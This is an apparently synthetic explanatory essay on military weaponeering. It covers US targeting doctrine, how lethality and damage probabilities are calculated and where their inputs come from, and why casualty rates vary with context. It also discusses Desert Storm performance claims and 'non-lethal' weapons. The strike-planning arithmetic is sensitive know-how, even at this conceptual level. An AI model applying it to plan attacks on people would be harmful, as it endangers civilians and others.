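# Weaponeering and the Division of Lethality Judgments Between People and Machines

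## What weaponeering is and where it sits in military targeting

Weaponeering is the part of military targeting that estimates what a given weapon will do to a given target and how much of it an attack would need. If a commander wants an enemy radar out of use for three days, someone on the staff has to work out which available weapons could do that, how many it would take, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The estimate, usually a probability, goes to the people who decide whether to attack and with what.

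Weaponeers estimate what each existing weapon would do under particular conditions. Although the word "weaponeering" joins "weapon" and "engineering", designing weapons is a separate job called weapons engineering.

The official US definition of weaponeering is in *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on how the American armed services choose and attack targets together. The 2018 edition (the Joint Chiefs revised the doctrine in April 2026) defines weaponeering as "determining the specific means required to create a desired effect on a given target".

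An earlier edition of the same manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002), defined weaponeering at greater length and more mechanically, as finding the quantity of a specific type of weapon, lethal or nonlethal, that would do a specific level of damage. It also listed what the weaponeer should consider: the target's vulnerability, the weapon's effects, its accuracy and reliability, the damage criterion (the stated result that counts as success) and the probability of a kill. The 2018 glossary drops the list and replaces "weapons" with "means" and "damage" with "effect", so jamming the radar now fits the definition as well as bombing it does. The 2018 edition describes an effect as a change in a target's physical or behavioural state. The newer wording has a drawback, because an analyst can observe and measure damage, but whether an effect is the right one depends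 on what the commander is trying to achieve.

Targeting covers selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. Weaponeering is part of the matching, and even a good weaponeering estimate does not determine whether anyone should attack the target.

### The targeting cycle

American doctrine divides this work into a six-phase targeting cycle. Staffs repeat the cycle throughout an operation, and the phases often overlap. The 2002 and 2018 editions divide the cycle the same way.

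In the first phase, the commander sets objectives, priorities and limits, and specifies who may approve what. The staff also chooses the measures it will later use to judge whether attacks worked.

In the second phase, target development, analysts study the enemy's systems, such as an air-defence network or a fuel supply, and break them down into components, individual targets and the parts each target needs to function. They assess how much each target contributes to its system and how easily it could be disabled. A radar that the enemy can repair overnight is a less valuable target than one that would take a month to replace. Candidates then go through validation, a check against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when military units may use force. Hospitals, embassies of neutral states and other protected places go on a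 separate no-strike list. The phase produces a ranked list of targets for the commander to approve.

The third phase is capabilities analysis, where most weaponeering happens. In the fourth, planners compare the results with the forces, munitions and support available. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the target list, and orders go out. In the fifth, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out, checking as they go that each target is still at its recorded location and still worth attacking.

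The sixth phase is combat assessment. Analysts estimate the damage, judge how the weapons performed, look at harm to civilians and recommend whether to attack again. In 2002 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave one branch of combat assessment, munitions effectiveness assessment, the job of comparing what weapons did with the weaponeering predictions made in the third phase.

### What goes into capabilities analysis and what comes out

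The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the third phase into four steps. First, analysts identify the target's weak points, where an effect would stop it from doing its job. Second, they assign capabilities to those weak points, which is the weaponeering step. Third, they discard pairings that are infeasible for other reasons. The manual's example is a weapon that would work well against the target but that the force has no authority to use in that country. Fourth, they estimate the wider effects of each remaining option, including collateral damage.

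The inputs to a weaponeering calculation are the target's characteristics, such as its size, shape and hardness, the delivery conditions, and the desired damage criterion or probability of damage. The output is either the predicted effectiveness of a particular weapon against a particular target or the number of weapons needed for the desired effect. A commander's planners normally want several solutions for each target, ranked by effectiveness, each with its own collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast, made before an attack, of harm to civilians and civilian objects.

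These estimates have two important limits. First, they describe only what happens when the weapon meets the target, and assume that it gets there. In the fourth phase, planners separately consider whether the aircraft will survive the enemy's defences and whether the weather will allow a release, and they may then factor this into the probability of damage. Second, the estimates hold only for the circumstances that produced them. Both editions warn users against applying a figure to different conditions, because small differences can change the result disproportionately.

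The editions differ on how far ahead an analyst should try to predict. In 2002 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called estimates of anything beyond the interaction of weapon and target too speculative to be of value in quantitative analysis. By 2018 analysts were also expected to estimate second-order and higher-order consequences in the effects step, including diplomatic fallout and the cost of post-war reconstruction. Commanders have good reason to worry about these consequences, but nobody has test data for them, so the estimates have less support than the munitions calculation done in the same phase.

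Weaponeering also happens outside the phase officially assigned to it. Staffs do a more detailed version in the later stages of target development, but only for high-priority targets because the work is laborious. They do it again, much faster, during execution.

### Where the figures come from

No staff could run its own tests for every weapon and target, so the figures come from a shared source. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) works under a charter of 10 December 1968 from the Army, Navy and Air Force commands that handled equipment and supply. Its tasks include keeping databases on weapons' effects, accuracy and reliability and on targets' vulnerability, standardising the methods of calculation, and publishing the results as the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness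 (JTCG/ME) Publications* (1996), an instruction that also bound the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, set out who was to prepare, distribute and use them. *Live Fire Test and Evaluation (LFT&E)*, a budget document from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), states that the manuals came to cover all major non-nuclear American weapons and that NATO and other allied forces use them too. The manuals are now largely software. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* reports that the officials who authorise strikes rely on these tools to determine the type and number of weapons and to limit the risk to civilians. In the 2023 fiscal year, according to DOT&E, the programme automatically collected over 90,000 "strike products", partly to check the tools.

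### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The cycle described so far, called deliberate targeting in doctrine, assumes that the staff has time to plan. The staff knows the target exists, develops it fully, and either schedules an attack or prepares one to launch on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets the plan missed, such as known targets that nobody expected to be able to reach and targets that nobody knew about. It normally happens within the current 24-hour period of operations, and the staff may have only minutes to act if the target is a vehicle about to drive away.

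The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Weaponeering is part of the "target" step, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the staff to confirm that the target is lawful and within the commander's guidance, weaponeer it, estimate collateral damage, draw up options, clear the area of friendly forces and obtain a decision. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out all six steps.

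Doctrine requires the same general standards of diligence at either speed, but it acknowledges that staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail before they attack it. Even a careful estimate may therefore rest on thin information. Doctrine's remedy is to do as much as possible before the target appears, by agreeing on priorities, procedures and tolerable risk. How much risk is tolerable depends on the war. The manual suggests that in a major campaign a commander may accept more danger to civilians and friendly troops to attack weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same danger may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

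### Who does what

The target analyst, whom doctrine calls a targeteer, establishes what the object is, what it does for the enemy, and which parts it depends on. The intelligence staff does most of this work. National intelligence agencies may also vet a target if the commander fears that analysts have misread it. Their replies don't bind the commander, and the manual states that vetting is meant to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

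The weaponeer, who has the required training, turns that case into options and works with planners on the chances of a weapon reaching the target. Trained and certified staff normally estimate collateral damage.

The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in the US military, reviews the choice of targets and forces and advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. Doctrine calls for a legal adviser to be immediately available at every level of command.

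Commanders set the objectives at the start, approve the target list in the middle and accept the risk. They can delegate much of this, and in dynamic targeting they have to. But when expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The casualty figure is not supposed to settle the matter at any level, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

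### Six judgments

Any attack involves six judgments, whether people or machines make them. Some are mainly factual, meaning that better evidence would settle them. Others are mainly evaluative, meaning that two people could agree on all the evidence and still reasonably disagree. The last column gives the usual arrangement under the 2018 doctrine.

| Judgment | Mainly | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
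| What the target is | Factual | Target analyst, with legal advice |
| What effect is wanted | Evaluative | Commander, with the staff working out the detail |
| What the weapon will do | Factual | Weaponeer |
| What harm civilians will suffer | Factual | Staff certified in collateral damage estimation |
| Whether that harm is acceptable | Evaluative | Commander, with legal advice |
| Whether to attack | Evaluative | Commander, or someone with delegated authority |

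A lethality judgment is any judgment about whether force will kill or destroy, to what extent, or whether that result is acceptable. Its factual part is the lethality estimate, usually the probability that a stated level of damage will occur.

The word "mainly" is in the table because identifying a target is largely a matter of fact but also involves a legal judgment. Whether a building is legally protected depends on its use at the time. A school that enemy troops have occupied can become a military objective, and may stop being one when they leave. So the analyst needs to know what is happening in the building now, and somebody has to decide which legal category it falls into.

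Choosing the wanted effect is a value judgment because it depends on the commander's purpose. In one case the manual raises, a commander may want to stop the enemy flying from an airfield but keep it usable for friendly aircraft after its capture. Another commander might want the same airfield wrecked. The two could agree on every fact about the airfield and still need different damage criteria.

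Whether an attack is acceptable depends partly on the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An attack that passes this test may still be a bad idea because it could sacrifice valuable intelligence or expose the force to more risk than the target justifies, so the decision to attack remains a separate judgment.

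The two kinds of judgment are easiest to confuse in the weaponeer's calculation. The arithmetic is factual, but the damage criterion and the required probability are inputs that someone has to choose. If a staff asks for a 90% chance of putting the radar out of use instead of 70%, the calculation will probably return more weapons, or a bigger one, which would put people living nearby in more danger. The staff can use physics to work out the added weapons and danger, but not to decide whether the extra 20 points justify them. An officer who sees only the recommended number of weapons may not notice that anyone made that choice.

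Machines now contribute to these judgments in two main ways. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Weaponeering programs are decision-support systems, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe targeting automation in general as decision support and warn against the temptation to substitute it for expertise. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so some of the six judgments are completed only after the last person involved has acted.

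## How a lethality estimate is calculated

An analyst starts a lethality estimate by breaking one weapon's success into steps. The weapon has to work, arrive close enough to the target, and then cause the damage named in the damage criterion. The analyst gives each step a probability and multiplies them. In a hypothetical case, a weapon works 90% of the time. When it works, it arrives close enough 60% of the time, and when it has done both, it causes the required damage 75% of the time. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.405.

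The second and third figures are conditional probabilities, which hold only if the earlier steps succeeded. Mistaking the 0.75 for the weapon's overall chance of success would overstate that chance by almost a factor of two.

Analysts can divide the chain more finely. An introductory text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists notes that somebody must also detect and locate the target, and that each such condition adds another term to the product. No term can exceed one, so adding terms can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. A high estimate may therefore result from a missing term as well as from a good weapon.

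Official estimates leave out the chance of getting through the enemy's defences, which planners consider separately. In the *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998), planners multiply this probability of arrival by the weaponeer's "probability of damage" to get a "damage expectancy". For non-nuclear weapons, the probability of damage already includes the weapon's reliability, so a planner who also included duds in the probability of arrival would count them twice.

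The estimate is a long-run rate. If a force repeated the invented attack a thousand times under the same conditions, about 405 attempts would succeed. The Air Force guide describes the result as a statistical average that "does not predict the outcome of every munition delivery".

### Delivery error, vulnerability and the damage criterion

Weapons rarely land exactly where their users aim them, and the distance between the aim point and the impact point is the delivery error. Analysts usually summarise this error with the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle that contains half of the impacts. If a hypothetical weapon has a CEP of 10 metres, half of the weapons land within 10 metres of the centre of the circle and half land farther away. The CEP is therefore not a maximum error, although people sometimes read it as one.

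To work out how far the other half stray, analysts have to assume a shape for the scatter, normally the bell-shaped normal distribution. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, justifies this because a firing error is usually the sum of several more or less independent small errors, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. If the scatter is also equally wide in all directions, about 94% of impacts fall within two CEPs. Washburn adds that analysts have used the convenient formula for circular scatter even where errors along the line of flight are much larger than errors across it, so the formula is at best approximate.

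The CEP also measures scatter around a centre, which may be in the wrong place. If the aim point is wrong, a weapon can land within a few metres of it every time and still miss the target.

Target vulnerability is how likely the target is to suffer the required damage once the weapon has arrived. That likelihood usually falls gradually with distance, although the invented chain counts the weapon as either close enough or not. Analysts describe the decline with a damage function, which gives the probability of the required damage at each miss distance. They average this function over the places where the weapon might land, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The second and third links of the chain are a simplified version of that average.

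The probability at each distance depends on which damage criterion the staff has chosen. A near miss might shut down a radar but leave it repairable by evening, which is a success under one criterion and a failure under another. The Air Force advises staffs to include time in the criterion, because disabling a target immediately may require a different weapon than disabling it later.

Whatever the criterion, the standard mathematics allows only two outcomes. In Washburn's notes, each shot either kills the target or leaves it unscathed. He concedes that this is often unrealistic but says practically all analysis depends on it. A shot that does half the required damage therefore counts as a failure, and two such shots count as two failures, even if their combined damage would have met the criterion.

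### Repeated attempts

With a success rate of 0.405, a single weapon will fail more often than not, and a commander who wants better odds will need several. It is easiest to calculate the chance that they all fail. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

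P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the invented case, a single attempt fails with probability 0.595. The chance of success rises to about 65% with two attempts, about 87% with four, and about 92.5% with five. If the commander has asked for 90%, the staff will recommend five weapons.

Each weapon adds less than the one before it, since it matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. The first adds about 40 percentage points and the fifth adds 5. Each of the last few points therefore takes more munitions, and puts anyone nearby in more danger, than the points before it.

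The recommendation also depends on the damage criterion. Suppose the 0.75 was the chance of putting the target out of use for a day, and the chance of wrecking it beyond repair is only 0.5. Then p falls to 0.27, and the staff needs eight weapons instead of five for a more than 90% chance of success. The three extra weapons are needed only because the definition of success is stricter, since the weapon and target are the same in both cases.

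### When every attempt fails together

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they are not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the target's recorded location is wrong, perhaps because an analyst confused two similar buildings or the target moved. If the location is right, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 0.925, as before. If it is wrong, all five fail. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.925, or about 0.74.

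| Attempts | If the location is certainly right | With a 20% chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.796 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | just under 0.8 |

The right-hand column can never exceed 0.8, however many weapons the force uses. A commander who insists on 90% can get it only if somebody reduces the doubt about the location.

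Washburn uses the term "bias error" for an error common to all the shots, such as a wrong target location or a misalignment between the aiming and launching systems. He distinguishes it from dispersion, the separate scatter of each shot. The simple formula no longer applies when there is a bias error, and he finds no simple, exact replacement. Bias errors in his account vary in size, so a small one may only reduce each weapon's chances. The invented case is an extreme one, in which the error is large enough to make every weapon fail.

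The effect of a 20% risk depends heavily on whether the weapons share it or face it separately. Suppose instead that the location is certain, but each weapon travels on its own aircraft, and each aircraft has an independent 20% chance of not getting through. A single attempt still succeeds with probability 0.324, as in the right-hand column, but five attempts now give about 0.86, and a sixth raises the probability above 90%. The attacker needs one more weapon if the risk is separate, but cannot reach the goal at all if it is shared. Nobody could tell from records of single attacks which kind of risk was present, because the success rate for one attempt is 0.324 either way.

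The same distinction explains a warning in the U.S. Air Force guide that analysts often get a wrong answer by combining the probabilities of damage for several aircraft before applying the probability of arrival. According to the guide, they should multiply the two probabilities for each aircraft first and then combine the results. With the invented numbers, the recommended order gives 0.86 and the other gives 0.74. The advice is sound if each aircraft gets through or fails independently of the others. If one storm or one unexpected air-defence battery would stop all of them, the order the guide warns against gives the better answer. The analyst therefore has to know what would cause the failures before choosing an order.

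Shared error also changes how a staff should interpret failure. Suppose five weapons have struck the recorded location and the target is still working. A staff that assumes independence will attribute this to bad luck, which would produce five failures about 7% of the time, and will give a sixth weapon the usual 0.405 chance of success. But if there was a 20% chance at the start that the location was wrong, five failures raise it to about 77% and lower the sixth weapon's chance of success to about 0.09, so the sensible response is to check the location again.

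The figure of 0.925 was arithmetically correct throughout. Its three decimal places came from the weapon data, but the result also depended on a belief about where the target was. The target analyst usually forms that belief, and the weaponeer takes it as given. A commander who reads 0.925 as the chance that the attack will work overlooks that the figure assumes the analyst's belief is correct.

Multiplying the probabilities together to report 0.74 is more honest, but a commander who sees only that number might reasonably ask for more weapons. A commander who sees "0.925 if the location is right, and we are 80% sure that it is" can tell that checking the location again would help more. A weapon sent to the wrong place also still explodes there, and this calculation counts that only as a failure to damage the target, regardless of who is there.

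### Where the inputs come from

The shared effectiveness manuals need data on weapons, targets and delivery accuracy, which analysts get from tests, combat records and simulations. Each source has gaps that the others only partly fill.

Tests offer the most control. The most realistic ones fire real munitions at a complete target with its fuel and ammunition on board. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that such tests had already produced surprises that other methods might have missed. But complete targets are expensive and hard to obtain, so the samples were generally too small for statistically reliable results. If five out of ten test firings succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Narrowing that range to between 0.4 and 0.6 takes about a hundred firings, and hardly any testers have that many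 targets.

When there is too little test data, experts estimate the missing values. GAO found that the most common measure of vulnerability, the probability of a kill given a hit, rested mainly on subjective engineering judgment, and that nobody had shown it to be statistically reliable or valid. The people who used the figures often did not know this. An engineer's judgment may well be good, and it is better than nothing, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether a 0.75 came from a hundred firings or from an experienced engineer's opinion.

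Combat records come from real conditions, but nobody controlled those conditions, and the records exist only for weapons that have been used in combat. The Air Force guide noted in 1998 that aircrews under pressure don't operate weapons as laboratory experts do, and that very little usable information of this type could be recovered from combat. It recommended carefully controlled test firings to fill some of the gaps and extrapolation for the rest. Collection has improved since then, and by the 2025 fiscal year the strike records that DOT&E describes included mission reports and video. But a strike record is most useful when somebody could see the result, and those strikes may not be typical.

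Simulation extends the estimates to combinations that nobody has tested, and it is the only method for weapons that do not yet exist. In a study of live-fire testing for the F-22 fighter, the National Academies noted that models built from test results are only as good as the underlying data. A model that matches the tests may also be wrong in conditions that the tests did not cover. In 1987, GAO called the vulnerability models inadequately validated and doubted that live-fire testing would ever supply enough data to validate them fully, though it expected the accumulating data to show whether revisions improved the predictions. It also found that claims that the models predicted well on average could mislead, and that claims that they predicted poorly were somewhat overstated. Supporters and opponents had cited the same data because they had not agreed on what would count as a successful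 prediction.

Those findings are almost forty years old and the tools have changed a great deal, but models still need to be checked against reality. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* states that realistic operational tests routinely reveal new ways for systems to fail, and calls for validating simulations with live data. Checks of the weaponeering tools continue while forces use them, and DOT&E counts more than 500 strike packages that used the tools in the 2025 fiscal year.

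A reorganisation in 2025 shrank DOT&E, the office that oversees much of this testing. It cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and its oversight list from 265 weapons programmes to 173, according to GAO figures cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff told auditors the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortfalls. That finding concerns weapons testing in general, but a fairly direct inference is that lethality estimates could also become less reliable, because analysts cannot allow for a fault that nobody has recorded.

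### What a single figure leaves out

Errors in weak inputs affect the estimate more than their size suggests, because the formula compounds them. If each of the three links in the invented chain is 0.1 too high, the true chance of success for one attempt is 0.26 instead of 0.405. Five weapons then give a chance of about 0.78 instead of 0.925, and it takes eight to exceed 0.9.

Errors in the inputs may cancel out over many different weapons and targets, but they can't within one attack, because all the weapons in it have the same true success rate. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of success for one attempt is either 0.26 or 0.55. The average is still 0.405. Five attempts would succeed with probability 0.78 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, which averages to 0.88. Putting the average chance of 0.405 into the formula gives 0.925, which is too high. Not knowing the weapon's true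 success rate therefore acts as another shared error, which is milder than a wrong location but present in every estimate based on little data.

Analysts can carry the uncertainty through the calculation. *Probability Distributions for Weapon System Effectiveness*, an American technical report, treats both the CEP and the distance at which a weapon is effective as uncertain, and derives a distribution for the chance that the target survives one shot. A commander could then see that the best estimate is 0.9 and that anything from 0.7 to 0.97 is plausible. Two options with the same best estimate might have very different ranges, and a cautious commander might prefer the narrower one. But the range reflects only the uncertainties the analyst included, so it won't account for the possibility that the target has moved if the model omits it.

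A probability of damage also does not measure how much the damage is worth. The Air Force guide warns against using it alone to compare targets, because the option with the higher probability may achieve less. In a hypothetical comparison, an attack that disables each of 5 objects with probability 0.8 disables 4 on average, while one that disables each of 20 with probability 0.5 disables 10. Whether disabling more objects is better depends on what the commander wants the attack to achieve.

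## Why the same weapon is more or less lethal in different contexts

A lethality estimate holds only for the use, target and conditions it describes, although people often talk about a weapon's lethality as if it were a fixed property, like its weight.

In *Armed Violence* (2001), Robin Coupland, a surgeon who advised the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the effects of weapons, applied this idea to all violence with weapons. He argued that the harm depends on four things: what the weapon can do, how many people have one, how vulnerable the victims are, and how far somebody intends to use force. If any of them is zero, there is no harm. He compared bombing with killing by machete. Bombing requires advanced technology, and the person who releases the bomb is far from the victims, at the end of a chain of command. Killing as many people with machetes requires many armed people,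 each with an extraordinary desire to kill. In both cases, the number of deaths also depends on whether the victims can find protection.

Few people would deny that all four matter, but it is harder to determine how much the death rate changes with circumstances when the weapon stays roughly the same.

### Deaths and injuries in battle and in massacres

*Mortality associated with use of weapons in armed conflicts* (Coupland and Meddings, 1999) reviewed the literature on armed conflicts and civilian mass shootings from 1929 to 1996 and compared the numbers of people wounded and killed. In wartime fighting, at least 2 people were wounded for each person killed, and sometimes as many as 13. When gunmen fired on people who were immobilised, in a confined space or unable to defend themselves, the ratio of wounded to killed was below 1, and in some cases 0.

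These ratios are easier to compare as death rates. If there are r wounded survivors for each death, the share of casualties who die is 1 ÷ (1 + r). Two wounded per death is a death rate of 33%, and 13 wounded per death is about 7%. A ratio below 1 means more than half died, and a ratio of 0 means nobody who was hit survived. Coupland and Meddings concluded that deaths from firearms depend on the context as well as on the weapon and its ammunition. They attributed the difference to how bullets damage the body and to the shooter's psychology.

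More recent figures mostly fit this pattern. *Trends and patterns of deaths, injuries and intentional disabilities* reports that, of 18,216 people with gunshot injuries in the Libyan conflict from 2012 to 2017, 4,721 died. In the United States, according to *Nonfatal Injuries Sustained in Mass Shootings in the US, 2012–2019*, people who survive being shot by somebody else outnumber those who die by two or three to one. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* counts 1,342 deaths and 2,084 non-fatal injuries in 184 fatal public mass shootings, also in the United States. For comparison with edged-weapon attacks, *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* reports that terrorist attacks with firearms killed 1.76 people for each person wounded.

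| Setting | Wounded per death | Share of casualties who died |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting in wars, 1929–96 | 2 to 13 | 7% to 33% |
| Gunshot injuries in Libya, 2012–17 | 2.9 | 26% |
| Shootings of one person by another, United States | 2 to 3 | 25% to 33% |
| Fatal public mass shootings, United States | 1.6 | 39% |
| Terrorist attacks with firearms | 0.6 | 64% |
| Firearms used on people unable to escape or defend themselves, 1929–96 | Below 1, sometimes 0 | Over 50%, sometimes 100% |

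The terrorism study also found a death rate of about 71% for edged weapons and 28% for explosives. The typical edged-weapon attack had a single victim at close range, while a bomb can injure many people at some distance, so these rates don't by themselves show that a knife is a deadlier weapon than a bomb.

None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. The 1999 review covers wars over almost seventy years, with different weapons and medicine, so it doesn't compare the same weapon across contexts. Massacres are more likely to enter the literature if many people died, and the American mass shootings were counted only if someone died. Both kinds of selection raise the measured death rate.

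Military statistics also differ in whom they count as wounded, since some include soldiers who soon return to duty and others leave them out. Suppose 20 soldiers die and 80 are wounded, and half of the wounded return to their unit within a few days. The death rate is 20% if the statistician counts everyone and 33% if the lightly wounded are excluded. That difference is a large part of the range for battle and comes only from how the wounded are counted, though counting could hardly explain a massacre with no survivors.

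The ratios also leave out everyone the attacker missed, so they give only the chance of death for a person who has been hit. That is just one of the probabilities combined in a lethality estimate. A weapon could have a high death rate on this measure and still rarely hit anyone.

The ratio of wounded to killed depends on the circumstances, so investigators can sometimes use it to infer what happened. *The Dirty War Index* (2008) proposes that this ratio among non-combatants can provide evidence of war crimes. If a force reports a battle and there are forty dead and no wounded, an investigator has reason to ask whether the dead were prisoners. The inference needs other evidence, since wounded people may have died because nobody could reach them.

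### How much depends on the weapon

The weapon itself still matters. *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* compares fatal and non-fatal criminal shootings in Boston. Calibre, the width of the bullet, was related to whether the victim lived but to no other observed feature of the shootings. The researchers estimated that replacing the larger-calibre guns with small-calibre ones would have cut the city's gun homicide rate by 39.5%, assuming the same number of wounds in the same places. They acknowledged that people who carried larger guns might have been more determined to kill in ways the data did not show.

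The Boston result is compatible with Coupland's view. Better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance on almost any road, but the distance still depends on the road and the speed. Similarly, researchers can measure what a weapon contributes to lethality by holding everything else steady, but this doesn't give them a death rate that applies everywhere.

Lethality figures can also be fairly stable within one type of setting. Coupland (1996) reviewed military medical data in *The Effect of Weapons* and found that the share of the wounded who died in the field had stayed between 18% and 22% since the Second World War. An analyst could reasonably start from those figures when forecasting casualties for another conventional war of that kind, but they would be a poor guide to what happens when soldiers fire into a crowd in a locked building.

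### Shelter, posture, terrain and medical care

Analysts who forecast harm to people must make assumptions about where those people are and what they are doing. Walls and trenches stop fragments, and a person lying down is a smaller target for most fragments than a person standing. A slope may shield people on its far side, and a hard surface may throw out fragments of its own.

A weapon's lethality also changes as people react to an attack. Suppose the first shell has a 10% chance of injuring any given soldier in an area. The soldiers then take cover, which lowers the chance to 2% for each later shell. Four shells would injure about 15% of them, but an analyst who used 10% for every shell would forecast about 34%. The simple formula for repeated attempts fails here, even without an error about the target's location, because the first shell changed the conditions for the rest.

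The effect of protection is hard to measure from casualty records. In *Assaults against U.S. law enforcement officers in the line-of-duty*, 83% of the officers who survived an assault were wearing body armour, compared with 67% of those who died. Armour probably explains some of the difference, but the officers who died were also more likely to have faced a firearm, and 61% of them had their main wound in the head, neck or throat, where a vest gives no protection.

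Medical care changes how many of the injured die, even when the weapon causes the same injuries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Study shows dramatic improvement in survival rates for battlefield casualties* (2015) describes research on British troops over ten years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, which its main author called the first scientific demonstration that survival had improved. The researchers also recorded how severe the injuries were, which matters because lighter wounds alone could have reduced deaths. However, more than 75% of firearm deaths in the United States occur before the victim reaches a hospital, so even perfect hospital treatment would prevent fewer than a quarter of them.

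The damage criterion determines whether an estimate should account for medical care. The quality of the hospital matters a great deal when an analyst is forecasting deaths, but it is irrelevant when success means that a soldier stops fighting immediately.

In the Libyan data, the order of two weapons by lethality depends on the criterion. Gunshots killed 26% of the people they injured and blasts killed 18%, so gunshots were more lethal if only deaths count. But blasts left 59% of their casualties alive with a lasting disability, compared with 17% for gunshots. Death and lasting disability together account for 77% of blast casualties and 43% of gunshot casualties.

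### Claimed and observed effects in Desert Storm

The evidence so far concerns injuries to people. For attacks on buildings and equipment, one of the fullest public comparisons of claims with results is GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the 43-day air campaign against Iraq in 1991. GAO checked Pentagon and manufacturer claims about weapon performance against the information air commanders had used at the time, which GAO called the best collected during the war.

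Many of the claims were too high. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had reported that 80% of bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO put the rate at between 41% and 60%, which it still considered highly effective, and listed reported hits that lacked corroboration or conflicted with other records. The Pentagon had also reported a 98% success rate for Tomahawk cruise missile launches, but a missile can launch successfully and still miss, and GAO found that the rate did not accurately reflect the missile's effectiveness.

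Some of the shortfall came from the conditions in which the weapons were used. Sensors that the Pentagon had described as able to work in bad weather were less capable than reported, or did not work at all, at higher altitudes or in cloud, smoke, dust or high humidity. Pilots tend to fly higher when fire from the ground is dangerous, so an air defence can make bombs less accurate even if it never hits an aircraft.

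GAO also found no support for the claim that one laser-guided bomb was enough for one target. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. The average for guided munitions ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons across twelve categories of target. This range is not a reliable measure of how hard each category was to destroy, because some categories may include larger sites, and pilots may have attacked some targets again after destroying them because nobody had confirmed the damage.

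The campaign against Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical sites shows a different weakness. According to wartime assessments, the coalition had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites on its list, or 76%. After the war, UN inspectors learned that the list had been incomplete. At all but three of the sites they investigated, they also found no evidence that chemical or biological weapons had been present during the campaign. The 76% may be a fair estimate of how many listed sites the bombing destroyed, but it is a poor measure of what happened to the weapons programmes.

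When GAO published a summary of its conclusions in 1996, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that the summary gave the impression that stealth aircraft and precision weapons had performed no better than older and cheaper ones, and called it about the worst military advice imaginable. GAO's 1997 letter, however, acknowledged that the performance of some advanced systems in combat may have been unprecedented. The evaluation shows that the published success rates were higher than the evidence supported, not that the weapons were bad. The rates were too high partly because of the conditions and partly because people had counted doubtful results as successes.

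### The dispute over "lethal" and "non-lethal"

If lethality depends on context, calling a weapon "non-lethal" is a prediction about how people will use it. Coupland, writing in his own name, objected to the term for this reason in 2001. Rubber bullets and tear gas had both been called non-lethal, and both had killed people. He pointed out that the promoters of such weapons considered only the effects of the design, not the vulnerability of the victims, such as people exposed to tear gas in a confined space.

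Many writers now prefer the term "less-lethal". According to *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile*, a medical case report on a serious injury from a rubber bullet, it covers weapons designed to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths. The label is more honest, but it still covers weapons with very different risks. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* estimates that if American police had used chemical agents in every encounter studied, 4% of people would have died or needed hospital treatment, compared with 13% for electrical weapons, 16% for impact weapons and 37% for police dogs.

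Coupland also asked whether soldiers would use a weapon more readily if they believed it could not kill. Suppose one weapon kills 1% of the people it hits and another kills 25%. If soldiers hit 1,000 people with the first because they think it harmless, but would have hit only 20 with the second, the first causes ten deaths and the second would have caused five. He raised the further possibility that troops might use a "non-lethal" weapon to disable people and then attack them with ordinary weapons. This would raise the death rate even if the "non-lethal" weapon itself killed no one.

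The ICRC made a similar argument against blinding lasers. Coupland reported in 1996 that it rejected supporters' claim that blinding an enemy was better than killing him, because an ordinary weapon such as a rifle kills only about a quarter of its casualties. Most of the people a laser would blind would otherwise have survived being shot, or might not have been hit at all.

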